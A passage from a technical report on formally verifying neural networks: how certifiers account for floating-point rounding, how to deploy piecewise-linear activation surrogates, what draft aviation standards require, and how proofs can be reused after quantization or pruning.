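Murray checked the theory in the proof assistant Rocq. The certifier is a separate Python program without a formal proof. It rejected all the false certificates found in the earlier searches and, on the altered models, certified nothing at the standard radii.

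### What covering the rounding costs

The table gives the percentage of test inputs that each method both certified and classified correctly. The last two columns are for ERAN, an older verifier that also accounts for rounding.

| Classifier | Murray, real arithmetic | Murray, float32 | Murray, float32 with measurements | ERAN, real arithmetic | ERAN, float32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 |
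| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 | not tested | not tested |

The drop is below 4 percentage points except on CIFAR-10, where it is 19. The rounding error grows with the norm of the input vector, while the allowance Lr grows with the radius. For CIFAR-10 the input norm is about 207 times the radius, compared with 35 times for EMNIST. Network size doesn't explain the difference, because the 62-class EMNIST model has the same hidden layers as the CIFAR-10 model.

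The measurements come from running the network a second time in float64. The distance between the two runs at x, plus a worst-case bound for the float64 run, gives a proved bound on the float32 error at x. The float64 run also measures how large the activations are, which tightens R for nearby inputs too. On CIFAR-10 this recovers more than half of the loss.

The choice of floating-point format matters more than any of this. After accounting for rounding, both tools kept all their certificates in float64 but could not certify anything in float16.

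### ERAN's treatment of rounding

Müller, Serre and colleagues (2020) present GPUPoly, the GPU version of ERAN, in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*. GPUPoly does every calculation in interval arithmetic, which they say covers all results possible under different rounding modes and orders of execution. It can verify a 34-layer network with a million neurons in about 35 milliseconds.

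GPUPoly's unmodified float32 mode verified 90 percent of the MNIST test set but at most 0.02 percent on the other four models, partly because the analysis itself then runs in float32 and accumulates its own rounding error. Murray therefore modified GPUPoly to run the analysis in float64 while still accounting for float32 rounding in the network's products. The last column of the table shows this version. It undercounts the rounding in float32 additions, so a full accounting would lower the verified percentages further. ERAN also certifies a smaller region around each input, so its columns are best compared with each other and not with Murray's.

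Murray explains from the source code that GPUPoly widens each product by one unit in its last place and adds nothing for reordered additions. If so, the claim that its intervals cover every order of addition seems too strong. For example, a neuron might have the products 2²⁴, −2²⁴ and ten 1s. Adding them in that order with widened products gives an interval from about 7 to 13. A program that adds −2²⁴ last loses each 1 to rounding and returns 0, which is outside that interval. The general bound on sums covers this case because it allows an error of about 24 around the exact value of 10. Murray accepts the claim about order without testing it.

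### Tanh falls outside the theory

Murray's theory requires an activation function that the program evaluates without rounding. ReLU, the absolute value and hard tanh qualify because they only select, clip or change the sign of a number. Tanh and sigmoid don't qualify, and sigmoid also violates the theory's requirement that the activation function be zero at zero, since sigmoid(0) is 1/2.

In the paper's final section, Murray expects that each activation that rounds would add one term to a bound already proved, and cites error analyses that show how to calculate it. For tanh, if the program's value is never more than t away from the true one, each neuron's output gains an error of at most t, so a layer of m neurons adds t√m to D. But nobody has yet included this term in the machine-checked theory.

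The size of t depends on the implementation. *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (2026) allows an error of up to 10 units in the last place for sigmoid and tanh, which for float32 outputs below 1 is at most 0.0000006. Bryngelson measured an error almost 3,000 times as large for tanh on Apple's accelerator, so where the hardware uses a coarse table, the table matters much more than the rounding around it.

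### Rounding error next to surrogate error

For the two-layer tanh network from earlier sections, the surrogate with chords 0.25 apart has an output gap of 0.034. By comparison, if the program's tanh is accurate to 10 units in the last place, the rounding error accumulated through both layers is bounded by about 76u at the output. Tanh contributes 55u of that bound, and the sums and products contribute the rest.

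| Format | u | Bound on rounding error at the output | Compared with the surrogate's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| float64 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ | negligible |
| float32 | 0.00000006 | 0.0000045 | about 7,000 times smaller |
| float16 | 0.0005 | 0.037 | about the same |
| bfloat16 | 0.004 | 0.30 | about 9 times larger |

In float32, the surrogate would need more than 1,000 chords per neuron before its error became as small as the rounding error. The rounding error is larger in float16, so adding chords soon stops helping.

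Wider layers make rounding matter more, because the worst-case rounding error of a sum grows with the number of terms. In the earlier random network with 100 neurons per layer, the float32 rounding error in one neuron's sum is at most about 0.00005, less than 1 percent of the chord error of 0.0061. With 4,096 neurons per layer and weights scaled down to match, the bound on the rounding error is 0.0125, about twice the chord error.

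Actual rounding errors are much smaller than this, because they have different signs and mostly cancel. Yao and colleagues ran BERT-large, Qwen3-8B and ResNet-152 on four types of GPU and compared the results of each operation. The differences were typically between 0.000001 and 0.00001 and didn't grow systematically with depth. For the transformers, worst-case bounds on the same operations were 100 to 1,000 times larger.

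They also tested whether errors within those worst-case bounds could change an answer. An attacker who could add any allowed error after each operation switched BERT-large to a chosen label in 15 to 59 percent of attempts, depending on how close that label was to winning. Worst-case bounds on individual operations are therefore too loose to prove that rounding never changes the label on those inputs. No attempt succeeded when the attacker had to stay within limits based on differences measured on sample inputs, but those limits aren't proved bounds.

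A probabilistic bound lies between the two. It grows with the square root of the number of terms, so for a sum of 4,096 terms it is about 16 times smaller than the worst-case bound. For one sum, it holds with probability at least 99.93 percent if rounding errors behave like random errors. But a large network computes millions of sums, and an attacker can look for inputs where the errors add up instead of cancelling.

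### Verifying the code itself

Another option is to verify the program's source code, including its rounding, as QNNVerifier does with the program checker ESBMC. Manino and colleagues used the benchmark NeuroCodeBench 2.0 to test how well such software verifiers work. It contains 912 C programs, ranging from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters, and each has a property known or believed to be true or false.

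Eight verifiers each had up to 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average, they gave a correct verdict on 11 percent of the programs, an incorrect verdict on 3 percent, and no verdict on the rest.

| Verifier | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 |
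| DIVINE | 9 | 0 |

Manino and colleagues help develop ESBMC, though they ran the version submitted to a 2024 competition without changing it. Most of the incorrect answers were false alarms, but in all ten of its incorrect answers, PeSCo declared an unsafe program safe, which is the more dangerous mistake.

Network size was the main obstacle. The average tool solved 42 percent of the problems about single layers with 2 to 10 inputs, but only 3 percent of those about reinforcement-learning controllers and none of those about networks that estimate probability densities. The networks in the last two groups have 64 to 512 neurons, about the size of many practical controllers.

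Smooth activations cause a further difficulty because the C language doesn't fix the exact results of functions such as tanh and exp. A verifier has to either assume what the library returns or analyse the library's code. Manino and colleagues added the code of two real libraries to the 180 programs that call such functions. Adding one of them, MUSL, removed almost all the incorrect answers from CBMC and Pinaka, but ESBMC solved fewer problems, and most of the new answers from CPAChecker and PeSCo were wrong.

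ESBMC's 2025 version solved 231 problems but got ten wrong, and its 2026 version solved 114 with no errors. For now, this approach is practical for checking one activation function or a very small layer. An engineer could use it to establish the value of t for the program's own tanh.

The benchmark also includes some evidence about ordinary networks. Manino and colleagues took 208 problems for which verifiers that assume real arithmetic had reported violations, translated the networks into float32 code, and reproduced a violation in all but two.

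### When a margin can absorb the rounding

For a float32 network with layers up to a few hundred neurons wide, adding the rounding bound to the margin usually makes little difference. The engineer should still calculate the bound from the actual weights, because the altered models had normal accuracy but about a million times the normal deviation. A correct bound for a network like that would be so large that the proof would fail, as it should.

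The bound must also apply to the calculation the program performs. It holds for any order of summation, but some libraries compute convolutions by a different algorithm, such as one based on Fourier transforms, and the intermediate results need their own bound. Some software also replaces extremely small results with zero. Murray found that TensorFlow does this in float32 and worked out the correction, a modest multiple of 10⁻³⁸ per operation.

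With float16 sums, or with layers thousands of neurons wide, the worst-case bound on rounding error can exceed any slack in the specification. The engineer can then run the sensitive sums in a higher-precision format, or restrict the proof to smaller regions and use float64 measurements as Murray does. Many accelerators multiply float16 numbers and add the products in float32, which should reduce the error considerably, but Murray leaves modelling these accelerators to future work.

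## Deploying the verified surrogate itself

If the deployed program computes the surrogate g, the safety argument no longer involves the smooth network f. The verifier has proved the specification on the network that runs, so the margin only has to cover the program's rounding. In the two-layer tanh network, g never exceeds 0.3734 while f reaches 0.377, so g meets a limit of 0.375 that f violates. The engineer still has to show that g does the task well enough and that the compiled program evaluates the same pieces the verifier analysed.

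### Swapping the activations after training

The swap keeps every trained weight and replaces only the activation functions:

1. Build g from the trained weights, and write its breakpoints, slopes and intercepts in the number format the program will use.
2. Use the output gap to bound how much the swap can change the accuracy.
3. Run g on the test set. If it misses the accuracy requirement, add pieces or train it further with the new activations in place.
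4. Freeze the weights and breakpoints, and only then run the verifier, because further training would invalidate the proof.
5. Export g, and compare the compiled program's outputs with those of the verified file.

In *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) modify a network that estimates a helicopter's weight at takeoff from 25 time steps of 14 flight measurements. The network is an LSTM, a recurrent design in which sigmoid "gates" set how much of a stored value carries over to the next step. They replaced each sigmoid with a clamp, which limits a number to between 0 and 1, because the sigmoid's exponential needs too much computation. They also clamped the outputs of the network's ReLUs, which could otherwise grow without limit. With the clamps, the stored value can rise by at most 1 per step, so it never exceeds 25.

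This clamp is a poor surrogate for the sigmoid, since at zero it returns 0 where the sigmoid returns 0.5. An error of that size leaves no useful output gap. Valot and colleagues propose further training if the accuracy falls short, and they report a mean error of 1.9 percent of the maximum takeoff weight, against a limit of 3 percent. Clamping z/4 + 1/2 instead of z would reduce the largest error to 0.119. This would add no computation at run time, because the engineer can build the 1/4 and the 1/2 into the weights and biases.

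### What the gap implies about accuracy

If f and g never differ by more than ε, their mean absolute errors on any test set differ by at most ε. For a classifier, replacing f with g can change the predicted label only on inputs where f's top score exceeds its second-highest by 2ε or less. The fraction of test inputs that meet this condition is an upper bound on the loss of accuracy, and it can be computed without running g.

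The mean squared error takes one more step. Let a be f's error on a sample and δ the change that the swap adds. Then (a + δ)² = a² + 2aδ + δ², so the mean squared error rises by at most

2ε · (mean absolute error of f) + ε².

*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) calculates budgets of this kind for aircraft software. The designer sets a limit for each accuracy measure, and the engineer works out how far the program's outputs can move without breaking any limit. However, the paper's formula for the squared error uses the absolute value of the mean signed error, where the argument above needs the mean absolute error. Suppose f's errors on two samples are +0.1 and −0.1, and the swap changes the outputs by +0.01 and −0.01. The mean signed error is zero, so the formula allows the squared error to rise by only 0.0001, but it actually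 rises by 0.0021.

The same substitution affects their formula for R², the share of variance that the network explains. This formula sets the tightest limit on how far an earlier weight estimator's outputs may move. They set that limit at 0.008, but using the mean absolute error in the formula lowers it to about 0.003. That is roughly the largest deviation they measured in float16, a format that passed their check.

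They measure these deviations on test samples and leave a sound proof of the bound to future work. For the activation swap, a proved limit on the output gap is such a bound.

### Getting the same pieces through the exporter

Developers usually export a trained network to a file in an exchange format such as ONNX, and a compiler or code generator turns the file into a program. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) warns that these tools make small changes in the process, such as quantizing some matrix multiplications for an accelerator. In their 2025 experiments, Valot and colleagues always had to alter the exported file before a code generator would accept it. None of the generators they considered supported the LSTM, so they rebuilt it by hand in another tool. They also note that ONNX doesn't define what happens when a result is too large for its number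 format.

The easiest way to lose the verified pieces is to export the activation under its old name. If the file contains an operation called "tanh", Apple's accelerator applies its own 33-knot table instead of the pieces the verifier analysed. The ReLU form avoids this because the accelerator computes ReLU as a plain maximum. The number format can change too. Bryngelson found that the accelerator's compiler accepts the float32 label but the hardware still multiplies in float16, so slopes frozen in float32 would be rounded again.

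An accelerator might also accept g's activation and fit a new table to it. Take the surrogate that joins the points of tanh at 0, 1 and 2. Its slope drops by 0.559 at z = 1. If the accelerator spreads 33 knots evenly from −3 to 3, the nearest knots are at 0.9375 and 1.125, and the straight line between them cuts off the corner. The error at z = 1 is

0.559 · 0.0625 · 0.125 / 0.1875 = 0.023.

The proof about g would then need a margin for the new table. Verifying the chip's own table, as described earlier, avoids this.

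To check the result, the engineer can run the compiled activation at every breakpoint, just to either side of it, and at the midpoint of each piece. A misplaced corner shows up as a difference near a breakpoint. With 16-bit inputs, testing every value is practical.

For the whole network, Valot and colleagues required the helicopter program to match the trained network bit for bit on the test set. Eight of nine combinations of processor, compiler and number format passed. The ninth used fused multiply-add, which rounds once after multiplying and adding instead of after each operation. A stricter compiler setting restored the match. A network with true sigmoids would be harder to match, because math libraries approximate the exponential differently.

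### What still rounds

Unlike ReLU and hard tanh, an activation with more pieces adds rounding error, because it computes m · z + b on each piece and rounds after both the multiplication and the addition. For a piecewise-linear tanh, the two errors together stay below 2u, where u is the unit roundoff, compared with the 10u allowed earlier for a library tanh. This lowers the rounding bound at the output of the two-layer network from about 76u to about 32u, or 0.0000019 in float32.

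In ReLU form, the activations add no rounding error, but the next layer sums many more terms. Replacing each 26-piece tanh neuron with 25 ReLUs in a layer of 100 neurons raises the worst-case factor for the next layer's sums from about 100u to about 2,500u. The engineer therefore has to calculate the bound for whichever form the program evaluates. The ReLU form does have the advantage of making g an ordinary ReLU network, which Murray's floating-point theory already covers.

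### Reasons for and against shipping g

Shipping g removes the parts of the argument that are easiest to get wrong. Nobody has to prove an output gap or remember to recompute it, and an auditor has one network to examine instead of two. Counterexamples are also more useful because, apart from rounding, any input the verifier returns makes the shipped network fail, so the engineer can start fixing the network immediately. On a processor with no fast exponential, evaluating a few linear pieces is also faster than computing tanh.

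The speed advantage can disappear when the surrogate has many pieces. If a layer of 100 tanh neurons feeds another 100 neurons, applying the matrix between them takes 10,000 multiplications. With each tanh replaced by a 26-piece surrogate in ReLU form, it takes 250,000. Finding the right segment and doing one multiplication and one addition takes much less computation, but some hardware can't look up segments efficiently. On a processor with a fast tanh instruction, the original network may be faster.

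Kinks cause problems for other software that differentiates the network. The slope of g jumps at each breakpoint, and its second derivative is zero everywhere else, so it provides no useful curvature information to an optimiser that relies on it. A clamp also has zero slope outside its limits. If a neuron's input is outside those limits for all the training data, further gradient training can't change its incoming weights.

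The larger drawback of deploying g is often that evidence the team has already collected on f may not apply to it. Average accuracy carries over to g through the bound on the gap between the two networks, but a field trial or a test of rare cases may depend on details that a bound on averages doesn't capture, so the team may have to repeat it. If a regulator has approved f, replacing it can reopen the approval.

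### Letting g supervise f

A team that wants to keep f can run both networks. The program uses f's output if it differs from g's by at most a chosen tolerance τ, and uses g's output otherwise. The program's output is therefore always within τ of g's. If the verifier has proved that g never exceeds c − τ, the combined system never exceeds c, even if f's lookup table is wrong or somebody has retrained f badly. This design doesn't need a proved bound on the gap between f and g, because the program checks the difference at every input. The margin still has to cover rounding in g and in the comparison.

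The recurrence's margin of 0.034 was too large to prove the limit of 0.40 on the two-layer network. With τ = 0.02, proving the limit only requires g to stay below 0.38, and g's maximum of 0.3734 leaves ample room for float32 rounding. The largest known difference between f and g is 0.0069, so g would rarely take over. If the engineer instead sets τ above the full proved budget of 0.060, g takes over only when something has gone wrong, so the comparison works as a fault detector.

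Writing the check as "use f only if the difference is at most τ" blocks a NaN from f. Any ordinary comparison with NaN is false, so "use g if the difference exceeds τ" would let it through.

In a feedback loop, switching between the networks can make the control jump by about τ. The earlier disturbance argument already covers these jumps, however often the program switches, because the output is always within τ of g's output.

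The guarantee covers only the input region on which the verifier analysed g, so the program also has to check that the input is inside that region. The helicopter estimator has a similar check, which marks the output as invalid when the measurements leave their defined range. If the two networks read their weights from the same corrupted file, their outputs can also agree but be wrong. Valot and colleagues verify a checksum of the stored weights before the network runs, which should catch most such corruption.

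Supervision by a second network makes most sense for controllers, where the safe range of outputs depends on the state and may have no simple formula. To enforce a fixed limit of 0.40, the program can clip f's output without a second network. If a classifier uses g's label whenever f and g disagree, it always returns g's label, so f has no effect on the result.

### What aviation guidance requires

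A draft aviation standard, ED-324, covers the step from a trained network to a running program. EUROCAE, a European standards body, is writing it jointly with SAE International, which calls it ARP6983. In the first phase of development, a team designs, trains and verifies the network. In the second, it turns the network into software for the target computer. A written description of the model links the two phases and must define every operation unambiguously. According to *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation*, the main objective of the second phase is "semantics preservation", meaning that the trained network keeps its behaviour on the final hardware.

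This doesn't have to mean identical bits. Valot and colleagues propose in the 2025 paper that a program preserves the semantics if it still meets every accuracy limit that the trained network met. They distinguish four levels of detail in the description:

- formulas on real numbers
- number formats, including what happens on overflow
- the order of operations and the approximation used for functions such as tanh
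- the use of the hardware, including its rounding and any fused instructions

Each further level allows the program to deviate less. The third level is easier to write for a piecewise-linear activation, because the list of pieces defines the activation.

On this reading, the best time to swap the activations is during the first phase. The team then tests and describes g itself, and only has to reproduce it in the second phase. If the team swaps later, the swap counts as a deviation from the trained network and uses part of the accuracy budget.

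EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, has published a concept paper on machine learning whose Issue 02 lists the objectives that apply again after a change. Moving an approved model to a new computing platform brings back all eleven of the main implementation objectives, but most of the work on data and training stands. A change of training framework brings back fifteen learning objectives as well. The list doesn't include a change to the model itself, and a note says that modifying previously developed models "is not warranted". Swapping the activations in an approved f would therefore probably count as developing a new model. (The concept paper also uses the term "surrogate model", but for a model that replaces a more complex simulation.)

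Neither document is settled. As of December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with publication planned for the 31st. The draft went out for public comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025), and slides from that month gave June 2026 as the target for publication (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). EASA (2026) invited comments until August 12 on a proposed Issue 03 of its guidance, which adds reinforcement learning and more advanced automation. In 2025, Valot and colleagues described EASA's guidance and ED-324 as limited to systems whose failure would have "Major" or "Minor" consequences, the less critical categories.

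Binding rules are developing separately. In response to the EU's AI Act, EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the framework to individual areas of aviation.

### When the shipped network changes again

A proof about g covers only the weights and pieces in the verified file. If the team later converts g to 8 bits or prunes it, the new version needs its own proof. The option that takes the least work is to treat the old g as the reference and apply the transfer lemma again.

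Suppose the weights of the two-layer g are rounded to multiples of 1/127 and its neuron outputs to multiples of 1/128, while its sums stay in high precision. The two weights of magnitude 0.5 each change by 0.0039, which can move the output by up to 0.0095. Rounding the four neuron outputs can move it by up to another 0.0215. The rounded network is therefore within 0.031 of the original and never exceeds 0.405. The limit of 0.45 still holds without rerunning the verifier, but the limit of 0.40 needs a new proof.

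When the slack is too small, parts of the old proof can still save time. Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022), in *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks*, present a tool called FANC that stores an intermediate result of the proof:

1. At some hidden layer of the original network, FANC grows a region, such as a box, for as long as the verifier can prove the property for every point in it. They call this region a template.
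2. For the changed network, FANC adjusts the template so that the property holds when the changed later layers process it.
3. For each input region, the verifier runs only as far as the hidden layer. If the range it computes there fits inside the template, the property holds.

In the paper's example, a neuron computes 5x₁ + 5x₂ for x₁ between 0 and 0.1 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.4, so its value lies between 1.5 and 2.5. If compression changes the first weight to 6, the upper end rises to 2.6. A template that allows values from 1 to 3 contains both ranges, so the verifier doesn't have to analyse the later layers again for this input region. The verifier skips more work when many input regions share a template.

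*MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) reuses a different part of the proof. When an exact solver for ReLU networks rules out a partial choice of neuron phases, some of those phases may be unnecessary for the contradiction. Removing them leaves a minimal unsat core. After compression, MUC-G4 checks whether each old core still gives a contradiction with the new weights. If it does, the solver can skip every combination that contains the core. Otherwise, it searches that part again.

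How well this works depends on the type of compression. For quantized ACAS Xu networks, at least 95 percent of the cores remained valid in 94 percent of the proofs. For digit classifiers with a fifth of their connections pruned, at least 80 percent of the cores remained valid in only 47 percent of the proofs, and 20 percent or fewer remained valid in 17 percent of the proofs. Three of the pruned problems took much longer with the old cores than without them.

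*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) presents IVAN, which saves the tree of case splits from the first proof, removes splits that helped little, and starts the new proof from the smaller tree.

| Tool | Change to the network | Compared with | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| FANC | Quantized to 16 or 8 bits | DeepZ from scratch | median 1.55, at most 4.1 |
| FANC | 10 to 90 percent pruned | DeepZ from scratch | median 1.48, at most 2.8 |
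| IVAN | Updated networks | Exact verifier from scratch | geometric mean 2.4, at most 43 |
| MUC-G4 | ACAS Xu, quantized | Basic solver by Li and Li | average 14.1 |
| MUC-G4 | Digit classifiers, 20 percent pruned | Basic solver by Li and Li | average 9.2 |

MUC-G4 has larger average speedups but isn't necessarily the fastest tool. Li and Li built a simple solver to isolate the effect of the cores, and they acknowledge that its overall performance may be unsatisfactory. The typical speedup over a strong verifier is closer to a factor of two, which matters most to a team that releases many versions.

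Both MUC-G4 and FANC describe quantization as a change to the weights, so rounding neuron outputs still needs its own error term. MUC-G4 requires g to be in ReLU form because it handles only ReLU, whereas FANC supports other activation functions.

A team that expects to compress its network can account for this during training. *Compression Aware Certified Training* (Xu and Singh, 2025) averages the training loss over the full network and several compressed versions of it. Quantizing with step size q moves each weight by at most q/2, so for quantization the method trains against the worst weight changes within that limit. In most of their tests, the compressed networks were more accurate and provably robust on more inputs than those from earlier methods. The compressed network still needs its own proof, but this training makes the verifier more likely to find one.
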